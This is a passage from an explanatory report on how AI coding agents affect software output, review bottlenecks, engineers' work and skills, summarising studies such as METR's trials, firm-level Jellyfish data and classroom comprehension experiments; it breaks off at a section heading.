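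Data on switching would show whether buyers treat two models as close substitutes. Economists measure this with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases of one product divided by the percentage change in a rival's price. If OpenAI cut its price by 10% and purchases of Anthropic's models fell by 2%, the elasticity would be 0.2, and few buyers would see the two as close substitutes. If purchases fell by 50%, the elasticity would be 5, and most buyers probably would. Researchers should measure routine and difficult work separately, because buyers can find models interchangeable for correcting a web page but not for rebuilding a payment system.

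Rippling could answer much of this for its own case by checking its records for whether reviewers accepted as many changes after the switch, whether those changes needed more repair later, and which tasks engineers kept on Claude. If OpenAI ended any discount and the work went back to Anthropic, that would indicate that Rippling was buying mainly on price. If the work stayed, either OpenAI's models suit Rippling better or its engineers no longer want to change tools.

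## Whether faster coding yields more finished software

One well-known experiment suggested that firms might end up with less working software if their developers use AI. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

### METR's two trials

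Willison (2025) recounts in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, although it had slowed them down.

The conditions made it hard for the tools of the time to help. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had about five years' experience with them. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also reported that the AI didn't use important context that nobody had written down, which Naur would have expected.

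Willison guessed that the developers were slower with AI because they were inexperienced with the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial, and the one developer with over 50 hours of practice in it was faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more practice than this group. Expert forecasters who knew how experienced the developers were had also predicted a large speedup. Rush thought at least five causes of the slowdown were likely.

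Bhati warns against applying the 19% figure to other developers or later tools, and the figure is now mostly of historical interest. The more durable finding is that developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to distrust any survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

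| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR reports the later results as a "speedup" of -18% and -4%, where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers who liked AI stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks that best showed its benefits.

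Some developers refused to join METR's study if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Over all ten, AI cuts the work from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of 66%.

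But the developer might never have done the 20-hour tasks without AI, because they weren't worth 20 hours. In that case, 66% overstates what the developer gained. A survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, separately about the speed and the value of their work in early 2026. The median answer was three times as fast for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times as much for value, depending on the wording of the question.

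Even the lower numbers may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value. It could see published work from two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

Timing single tasks is also difficult because many developers no longer know how long a task took. They start an agent on it and work on something else while it runs. It is easier to count what a whole firm produces.

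### What happened in 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. An event might be a saved change to code, a calendar meeting, or an update to an "issue" in Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them done.

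Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of AI tools by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Suppose two firms each resolve 100 issues a month. The first adopts agents in June and the second in December. By September the first resolves 112 a month and the second 107. The second firm hasn't adopted agents yet, so its increase of seven must have other causes. Subtracting that from the first firm's increase of 12 leaves five issues a month to attribute to agents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, and Chen and Stratton applied it to hundreds of firms.

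| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Issues and whole projects completed | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work. If the 23% rise in pull requests is about right, at most about half of it (12/23) led to finished software, and possibly none of it did. Chen and Stratton also checked whether the firms' issues had become larger, which would mean that the same count represented more work. They trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction didn't change.

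They attribute the lost gains to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The study also found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total workforce, but its estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

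The design depends on early and late adopters following similar trends before adoption. Chen and Stratton argue that a firm's adoption date depends largely on how long its legal checks, security approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, though a firm expecting a busy year might rush these steps.

A firm counts as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tools, and engineers at the other firms may be using AI through personal accounts. Both problems would make the estimated effects on code and on completed work too small, so they don't explain why code rose while completed work barely changed.

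A more serious concern is that a count of resolved issues can miss valuable work. If managers plan 20 issues for every two weeks, a team that finishes early may spend the remaining time improving tests or tidying old code. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study, suggests that this may be happening, and adds that many firms use AI for minor bugs instead of important features.

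The data also stop in March 2026, before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and before OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Firms that adopted agents over the winter had only a few months to change how they worked. Electric motors and computers took far longer to change how factories and offices ran, so a small effect this early is weak evidence about the size of the eventual one.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied individual developers instead of firms, following more than 100,000 on GitHub. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work while a developer supervises, and agents that work alone and return a pull request. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

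| Outcome | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a numbered version of a program that people can install. The supervised agents alone raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor probably had this study in mind when they compared an eightfold rise in code with a 30% rise in releases, but the eightfold rise in the study came with a 20% rise in releases.

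These effects are many times larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because the two studies average differently. Demirer and colleagues take the mean of individual developers' percentage changes. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the mean change is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Less active developers had the largest percentage gains in commits, so this method gives a higher number than the growth in total commits, which is what a firm cares about.

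People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They used the earlier period because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects.

The measured effect of AI on output can depend heavily on the comparison chosen. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produce about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves did a year earlier. Osmani takes this to mean four times the code for a tenth more value. It could equally mean that the most prolific developers adopted AI first.

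The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 may overstate how much of the extra coding fails to reach releases. To calculate a percentage change in releases, Demirer and colleagues had to drop everyone who hadn't made a release in the weeks before adoption. Their commit estimates cover 17,346 Claude Code users, but their release estimates cover only 2,800 of them. Developers who publish regularly are likely to be more active, and more active developers had smaller percentage gains in commits and may have had smaller gains in releases too. Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a project that puts out a version every month will show no change even if each version has twice as many improvements.

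Still, the effect shrinks at every step, and the researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model depends on how well one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. At zero it can't do so at all. Their results fit a σ of 0.25. When code output rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output then rises by a factor of

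[θ*A*⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the weight of code, as opposed to human effort, in that stage. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. So on these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the first doubling, and a still faster coding agent adds almost nothing until people or machines can do more of the later work. The calculation does hold human effort fixed at each stage, whereas in practice a developer who saves time on coding can spend it on review.

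Published software may also go unused. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores up to May 2026. The numbers rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less in Google Play, and barely changed on SourceForge. Total use of new programs in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new programs failed to find even a small audience. The extra programs may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the study can't establish which. It also excludes software that firms write for their own use, such as the billing system in the earlier example.

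Writing code faster at first can slow later work. Malo and colleagues summarize a 2026 study by He and colleagues, which found that projects that adopted Cursor had an early gain in development speed along with a lasting rise in code complexity. Complex code is harder to change safely. In the billing example, an agent can write a second copy of the upgrade formula in seconds, but the copy makes every later price change slower and riskier. A study that follows developers for 30 weeks may measure the time saved but miss most of these later problems.

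### The bottleneck as a sum

Brooks's formula gave the gain from cutting a task to zero. A slightly more general version, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the gain from making the task *s* times as fast when it takes up a share *a* of the work:

output factor = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. If the share is 30% and agents make coding five times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.3/5), or about 1.32.

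That assumes everything else takes as long as before. If review was 20% of the work and now takes a fifth longer per change, because changes are bigger or need more rounds of revision, the overall speedup falls to 1/(0.7 + 0.04 + 0.06) = 1.25. The table shows the same calculation for work that used to take 100 hours.

| Case | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Output factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
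| Before agents | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding five times as fast | 6 | 20 | 50 | 76 | 1.32 |
| Review also takes a fifth longer | 6 | 24 | 50 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Review takes twice as long | 6 | 40 | 50 | 96 | 1.04 |

Agents save 24 hours of coding here, so the gain disappears if review goes from 20 hours to 44. An increase that large would be extreme, but a near doubling may be realistic. In data Dubach cites on more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and the usual measures of software delivery stayed flat.

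Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant gain is about what we should expect from a modest speedup of one part of the job, even if review had caused no trouble. If agents made coding 30% faster in their firms, and coding was 30% of the work, the same calculation shows that output should have risen by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.3/1.3) = 1.07. A 7% rise is well within the range their study couldn't rule out. Their finding doesn't show that the effort was wasted, or what would happen in firms where coding became five times as fast.

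Besides the hours of work they take, changes also wait in line for review. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 12 changes a week. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to approval is 1/(capacity − arrivals) weeks. That is half a week when 10 changes arrive each week, and two weeks when 11.5 do. So 15% more changes make the average time four times as long, although no reviewer has become slower. At 13 changes a week, the team still finishes only 12, so the queue grows without end.

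O'Reilly describes something similar in data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. The data, from 28 million runs, showed a lot of activity on changes in progress, but the number of changes reaching the main version of the code was flat or falling.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence that faster coding can produce faster results comes from Anthropic, where the finished product is a better model. In a November assessment, METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

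On the main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

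Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. To explain that gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so it may not reflect progress on messier work.

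A doubling is far more than the 12% that Chen and Stratton allow for ordinary firms, but far less than the 8-fold and then 45-fold rise in code that Anthropic has reported. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, worked out how a doubling could be consistent with the 8-fold figure from the spring.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and still do. In the standard economic model for that case, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5 = 2.83. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. If labor has a weight of 0.55, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. METR's estimate implies a similar speedup, since 80% of the extra 0.9 would put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times the old pace.

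The later figure of 45 matches less well, since the same formulas then give a speedup of about 2.8, at the very top of METR's interval. The two code figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the most likely explanation is that much of the newer code is worth less than the old.

Kwa gives two reasons why writing more code might not yield as much more finished software. The first is that AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The second is that people use AI to build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a colleague's tool for drawing a map of a project's tasks. Kwa guesses that code of this kind might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

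He also points out that a strict bottleneck can't explain why Anthropic's staff are writing eight times as much code. Under a strict bottleneck, every research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If each takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would let the researcher do only twice as much of the other work, which would require only twice as much code. Either extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, for example by letting people run an experiment instead of arguing about it, or the staff are writing a lot of code they don't need.

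A research laboratory may well have more room for the first than a company that sells subscriptions. Its engineers can run an experiment without asking a customer and learn from a benchmark within hours whether it worked. The company with the billing bug could also test ten pricing formulas in an afternoon, but it still wouldn't know which one its customers would accept.

Review is still a problem at Anthropic. O'Reilly quotes a June talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, who said that verification, review and security now hold her team up, and writing code and tests rarely does. Yet METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Both accounts can be true if agents are also speeding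 up the later stages, though less than they speed up coding.

### Whether agents can take over the reviewing

In the 100-hour example, review had grown to 24 hours. If agents did half of that, the total would fall to 68 hours and output would be 1.47 times the original level. If they did all of it, the total would fall to 56 hours and output would be 1.79 times the original level. Either change would save more time than any further speedup in coding, since making coding instant would save only 6 hours. Output still wouldn't double, because the other 50 hours of work would remain.

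Firms are already trying agents for code review on a large scale. Osmani reports that GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, up tenfold in less than a year, and that agents take part in more than a fifth of all code reviews on GitHub.

Many projects have removed the bottleneck more simply, by skipping review. Votazz (2026) describes a study of popular GitHub projects in which 61% of agents' pull requests were merged or closed without review. Of those that were reviewed, only about 10% had purely human reviewers. The 61% includes changes that people rejected without comment or forgot about, so it doesn't show that most agent code is merged without review. Still, with so many pull requests skipping review, a faster queue doesn't prove that automated review works well.

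Whether the agents are good enough depends on which bugs they catch, and the available figures don't fully show this. In Anthropic's test, automated review would have caught about a third of a set of past bugs, all of which engineers had missed. The test therefore shows what an agent adds to human review, but not what a firm would lose by dropping human reviewers.

Suppose 100 changes contain ten serious bugs, and human reviewers catch six. An agent that catches a third of the bugs they miss would reduce the number reaching customers from four to fewer than three. If the firm then stops using human reviewers, the agent has to catch six of the original ten by itself to match what the reviewers caught without it. It might catch more, or it might be good at finding the bugs people overlook but poor at finding the ones an experienced colleague spots because they remember what happened the last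 time somebody changed the billing code.

Bhati also worries about models approving other models' work, but he would match the checks to the risk rather than have a person read every line, which would limit the firm's output to what its people could read. A documentation fix might need almost no checks, while a change to payments might need security scans, tests written by people, approval from the team responsible, and a trial release to a small number of customers.

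Ordinary programs can do part of this more cheaply than people or models. Meta has a system in which a language model writes tests and a program discards the bad ones, so engineers never have to read tests that don't run. In one evaluation that Bhati cites, 75% of the generated tests ran, 57% passed reliably and 25% checked code that no earlier test had covered. In wider trials inside the company, engineers accepted 73% of the tests that the system recommended.

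Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer thinks AI will be able to ease the later bottlenecks as it improves. In his team's model, the gain is limited only while a person has to look at each piece of an agent's output. An agent that halved review time would raise the limit, and one that people trusted to approve changes by itself would remove it from that stage.

Chen and Stratton's method could show whether this is happening. Firms are adopting automated review at different times, as they did coding agents, and Jellyfish presumably still has their records. With data from after March 2026, researchers could check whether firms that let agents approve changes then completed more issues than firms that hadn't yet. They would also need to count the changes that later had to be undone or repaired, because a firm's output could appear to rise if these were ignored.

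A firm could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning its lower-risk changes to review by an agent or a human and tracking the serious bugs that reach customers. Such bugs are rare, so the firm would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a bug rate of 3% from one of 2%. A large software company merges that many in weeks, but a small one might take years. A quicker test would be to plant known bugs in a few hundred changes and compare how many each finds, although planted bugs may be easier to spot than real ones.

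If a firm has agents review its code, the number of features it finishes can show whether review was the main bottleneck. If the agents keep bugs out as well as people did and the firm finishes more features, review was the main bottleneck and the agents have removed it. If reviews get faster but the firm finishes the same number of features, the delay is elsewhere, probably among the people who decide what to build.

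## What engineers do when agents write the code

Reading code has always been a large part of an engineer's job. JetBrains Research (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers spent about 70% of their time reading, navigating and reviewing code. Agents have changed this work, because more of the code engineers read is now code that no colleague wrote or can explain.

### Where the time goes

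Experienced developers tend to plan a change before they hand it to an agent and to check what comes back. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding from observations of 13 developers at work and a survey of 99.

Of the 20 agent builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 18 also use coding agents in their daily work. Sixteen said they now write software faster, and none said they write it slower. Their effort has moved to reviewing agents' code and to writing specifications, which they test and store alongside the code. They also spend a lot of time measuring how well an agent performs, and one team builds its own benchmark for almost every feature. A company that uses agents but doesn't build them probably does much less of this measurement.

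In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They handed over tasks that were self-contained, boring or easy to check, and kept design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organization. Some spent more time on a task when they used Claude, generally because they had to clean up or understand its code. The best model they had was Claude Opus 4, which is far behind today's models, so they can probably delegate more now.

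Few people direct several agents at once, but the practice is well established. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed how people use Codex, in a study for its maker, OpenAI. Just over 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, so Boris Cherny's use of hundreds of agents in a morning is very unusual. About 27% used "skills", saved instructions for recurring tasks. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

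How carefully people check an agent's work depends partly on their place in the project. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examines 9,427 pull requests that agents had written for open-source projects by August 2025. It compares 390 core developers, who contribute the most to their projects, with 1,311 peripheral ones. Core developers used agents mainly for documentation and tests, while peripheral developers also used them for many bug fixes and new features. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge an agent's change without running any automated checks.

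Both groups accepted about 74% of agents' pull requests without modifying the code. Only 22% of the accepted pull requests (1,501 of 6,819) had any review comments. Some reviewers presumably read the code and had nothing to say, but the low rate of comments doesn't fit well with the careful checking that Huang and colleagues observed. Developers may check more carefully when a researcher is watching, or when the software belongs to their employer.

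### A hundred thousand lines in six months

Lyu and colleagues interviewed someone with more than 16 years in the industry who had not written a line of code for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines in that time. That is about 800 lines per working day. Reading them carefully at 300 lines an hour would take more than two and a half hours a day, not counting the time needed to decide what the agents should do next.

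Engineers spend part of the remaining time finding out things that nobody has written down. The interviewee's agents stop and ask when they need information they don't have. A person then has to find the colleague who knows and turn the answer into instructions. For example, an agent working on the billing system might ask whether a customer who upgrades on the last day of the month should pay anything, which only someone in pricing would know.

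One interviewee doesn't claim to understand all the code and moves on if it works, but admits that "the person who suffers is still yourself" when the code later needs reorganizing and they don't know where to start. Lyu and colleagues call it comprehension debt when a team accepts code before anyone can explain it or change it safely. Another interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and are now 10,000 or 20,000, so people have begun to give up reading them.

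Colleagues sometimes inherit the debt. A third interviewee complained that reviewers now do checks the submitter should have done. An engineer who submits twice as much code may look twice as productive while a colleague spends hours working out what it does.

### Writing in languages you don't know

Agents also let engineers take on work they would previously have left to someone else. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) models this as deciding whether an unfamiliar programming language is worth the effort.

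Suppose a Python developer has an idea for an iPhone app that would be worth 40 hours of her time. Learning enough Swift, the usual language for such apps, would take her 100 hours alone or 60 with a chatbot explaining it, so she doesn't start. If an agent writes the Swift and she needs only 15 hours to specify and check the app, it becomes worthwhile. Quispe and Xu call the languages that become practical only with an agent the "activation band."

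The model predicts that a developer will take up more new languages if she has more useful ones left to take up and if she is good at specifying and checking work. If ten languages would be useful, a specialist who knows two has eight left, while a generalist who knows seven has three. Specialists are therefore predicted to take up the most new languages.

Quispe and Xu tested this on 5,346 GitHub developers. They counted each developer as adopting Claude Code on the date of the first change that developer credited to it. In that month, the number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 (many developers had months with no code), and the number they had never used before rose by 1.2. Specialists started two to three times as many new languages as generalists who had been equally active.

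As Quispe and Xu acknowledge, the study can't show that Claude Code caused all of this. A developer who has already decided to write an app in Rust may install Claude Code for that purpose, and the two would appear in the data together. When Quispe and Xu removed every change credited to Claude, about two-thirds of the rise in languages remained. That could mean developers were learning the languages, or that they used agents without crediting them.

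Quispe and Xu claim only that developers can now produce software in more languages, not that they have learned those languages. In their model, an agent's work has no value to someone who can't specify and check it. A developer who can't read Rust can still check a Rust program by running it, which is enough for some programs but not for others.

The same applies to the border between engineering and design. One of Anthropic's back-end engineers, who works on the parts of a system that users don't see, built a complicated user interface with Claude. The designers were surprised, and the engineer told them Claude had done it. The designers could judge the result by looking at it. But if a designer asked an agent to change the billing code, looking at the page wouldn't reveal that a yearly customer was about to be billed $1,800.

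Product managers are starting to build software too. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a product manager now builds a demo first, perhaps before writing any requirements. Outside OpenAI, the number of people using Codex mainly for something other than software development has grown faster than the number of developers using it. This is close to what Cherny means by "builders". In the cases so far, though, the main effect has been fewer handoffs between people. An engineer at Anthropic said that a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could become a couple of hours of working with colleagues in the same room.

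### What agent users understand about their own code

Checking an agent's work requires understanding it, and several experiments in 2026 measured how much people understand. Of these, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to the way people use coding agents.

Balepur and colleagues recruited 59 computer science students at two American colleges and dropped five who failed attention checks. The other 54 had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variation of tic-tac-toe, played on a five-by-five board with two moves per turn. The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1: an agent that edited the student's files, or a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves.

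The students didn't know that they would be quizzed on their own code. They had to answer 12 questions without looking at the code, apart from any snippets in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, and this time everyone used the chatbot.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. They understood less of what they had submitted:

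| Question about the student's own code | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so students who used the agent could barely recognize their own code. That isn't surprising, since they hadn't typed it, and it may not matter much. The result on the third question is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what a piece of code is for can't easily judge whether it is right.

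The last row shows the most favorable result for agents. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is a large part of maintenance. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but the chatbot users found them harder than any other kind. The agent users also had about 50% more JavaScript to remember, 125 lines compared with 83, probably because they had completed more of the task.

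When the students had to extend their code without the agent, the two groups did about equally well. A statistical breakdown suggests that starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, while understanding it less lowered them by about 20. This breakdown is less certain than the quiz result, because Balepur and colleagues assigned the assistants at random but could only observe how well each student understood the code.

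Students who knew more about web development before the study understood their code better, whichever assistant they had. But those who used the agent didn't submit better work than novices who used it, so an employer couldn't have told the two groups apart from the finished page alone.

The seven students who accepted the agent's edits file by file scored 78% on the quiz, while the six who let edits through by sending another prompt scored 62%. Careful review may explain only part of that gap, because the first group had also known more beforehand. Even that group scored below the chatbot users' average of about 84%.

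### What people learn on the way

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested whether people who use AI learn the skill that a task requires. The study recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

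The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The group without AI had made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter at least as much as whether they had it:

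| What people did with the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked one or two questions, then ended up having it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
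| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions causes learning. People who are curious about Trio would probably ask more questions and score higher anyway. But it does suggest that an engineer can use AI and still learn, for only a few extra minutes of work.

A third experiment tested something closer to code review. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then asked them to find faults planted in both pieces and in a third they had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written by hand, 80% in the code they had produced with the assistant,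 and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

The assistant cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds. Participants later spent 30 seconds longer looking for faults in code they had written with it, so it would take 20 such searches to use up the ten minutes saved. The faults they missed are a bigger problem, because each piece of code contained four, and participants missed about one more for every three pieces they had written with the assistant than for every three they had written without it.

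An engineer reviewing a pull request from an agent that worked alone may be closer to the participants in the third condition, who missed a third of the faults. Those participants had an easier task than a reviewer, because the code was very short and they knew it contained faults.

### Whether supervisors can keep their skills

These results raise a problem that Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, calls the "supervision paradox". Engineers need to recognize bad code to supervise an agent, and they have mostly learned to do so by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. If agents do that work, engineers get less practice at the skill they need to supervise them.

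Some evidence suggests that the skill matters. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested ten developers who used a coding agent in March 2026. Four of the five best performers were also among the five who understood the work best. With only ten people, though, an overlap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

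The evidence that engineers are losing the skill is weaker. Each of the three experiments lasted a single session, and two compared working with a chat assistant to working without AI. They show that people learn less from a task when AI does more of it, but not what happens after two years. An engineer who learns half as much from each task but does three times as many might end up knowing more. Someone with 15 years of experience may lose the skill slowly, so the problem is likely to be worse for people starting now. A senior engineer at Anthropic, who learned to judge code "the hard way", made the same point.

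Engineers may also be learning less from their colleagues. Anthropic's staff now take many questions to Claude first, and some senior engineers noticed that junior colleagues ask them less often. Claude may well give a better answer about a library such as Trio, but a colleague can add what went wrong when someone last made a similar change, for example that a change to the billing code led to refunds.

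A firm could measure the loss of skill directly by planting a few known faults in agents' pull requests every year and recording how many its engineers catch. If the share caught fell among engineers who had stopped writing code but not among those who still wrote some, the firm would know that having engineers write some code was worth the money.

### The comparison with compilers

Some engineers think the worry will pass, as an earlier one did. Programmers once wrote machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly. When compilers began to generate it, some people didn't trust the result and wanted to check it. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed recalls this and expects that "AI will be the same thing." Almost nobody reads machine code now, and most engineers couldn't, but software hasn't become worse as a result.

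The comparison with compilers shows that a profession can lose a skill without harm, and that people can depend on code they have never read if they have good reason to trust whatever produced it. But the reasons for trusting a compiler mostly don't apply to a coding agent.

The same compiler, given the same program and settings, normally produces the same machine code, but an agent can write different code each time it gets the same request. The agent can also change when the company that supplies the model updates it, even if its owner has done nothing. So an engineer who carefully checked an agent's work last month can't assume that the same request will produce equally good work today.

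A more important difference is that a compiler has a fixed specification, which defines what nearly every valid statement means, so the compiler rarely has to guess what the programmer wants. A request in English leaves many cases open. Suppose a customer upgrades with 7 days left in a 31-day month, and the price difference is $30. The customer owes $6.774, which the software could round to $6.77 or $6.78. If the request doesn't mention rounding, the agent has to pick one. Making the agent deterministic wouldn't solve this, because it would pick the same one every time.

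A compiler also has millions of users, so when one of them finds a fault, its makers can fix it for everyone. But the code an agent writes for a company's billing system is new, and perhaps only that company's customers will ever test it.

The comparison works best where a task has an almost complete specification. When agents rebuild an existing program, as in MirrorCode or the rewrite of Bun, anyone can compare the old and new versions on as many inputs as they like, so there is much less reason to read the code.

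The interviewee who made the comparison also suggested a way to make it fit ordinary software better. A team could keep its specifications and tests and have an agent regenerate the program, just as programmers keep source code and have a compiler regenerate the machine code. About 67% of the builders Lyu and colleagues surveyed thought this would be effective. But where the specification leaves a case open, each new version might handle it differently, so some customers' bills could change by a cent for no reason anyone could explain. To prevent this, the team would have to write down everything its customers rely on, and by then the specification might be almost as long as the program.

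### Which of the new duties would last

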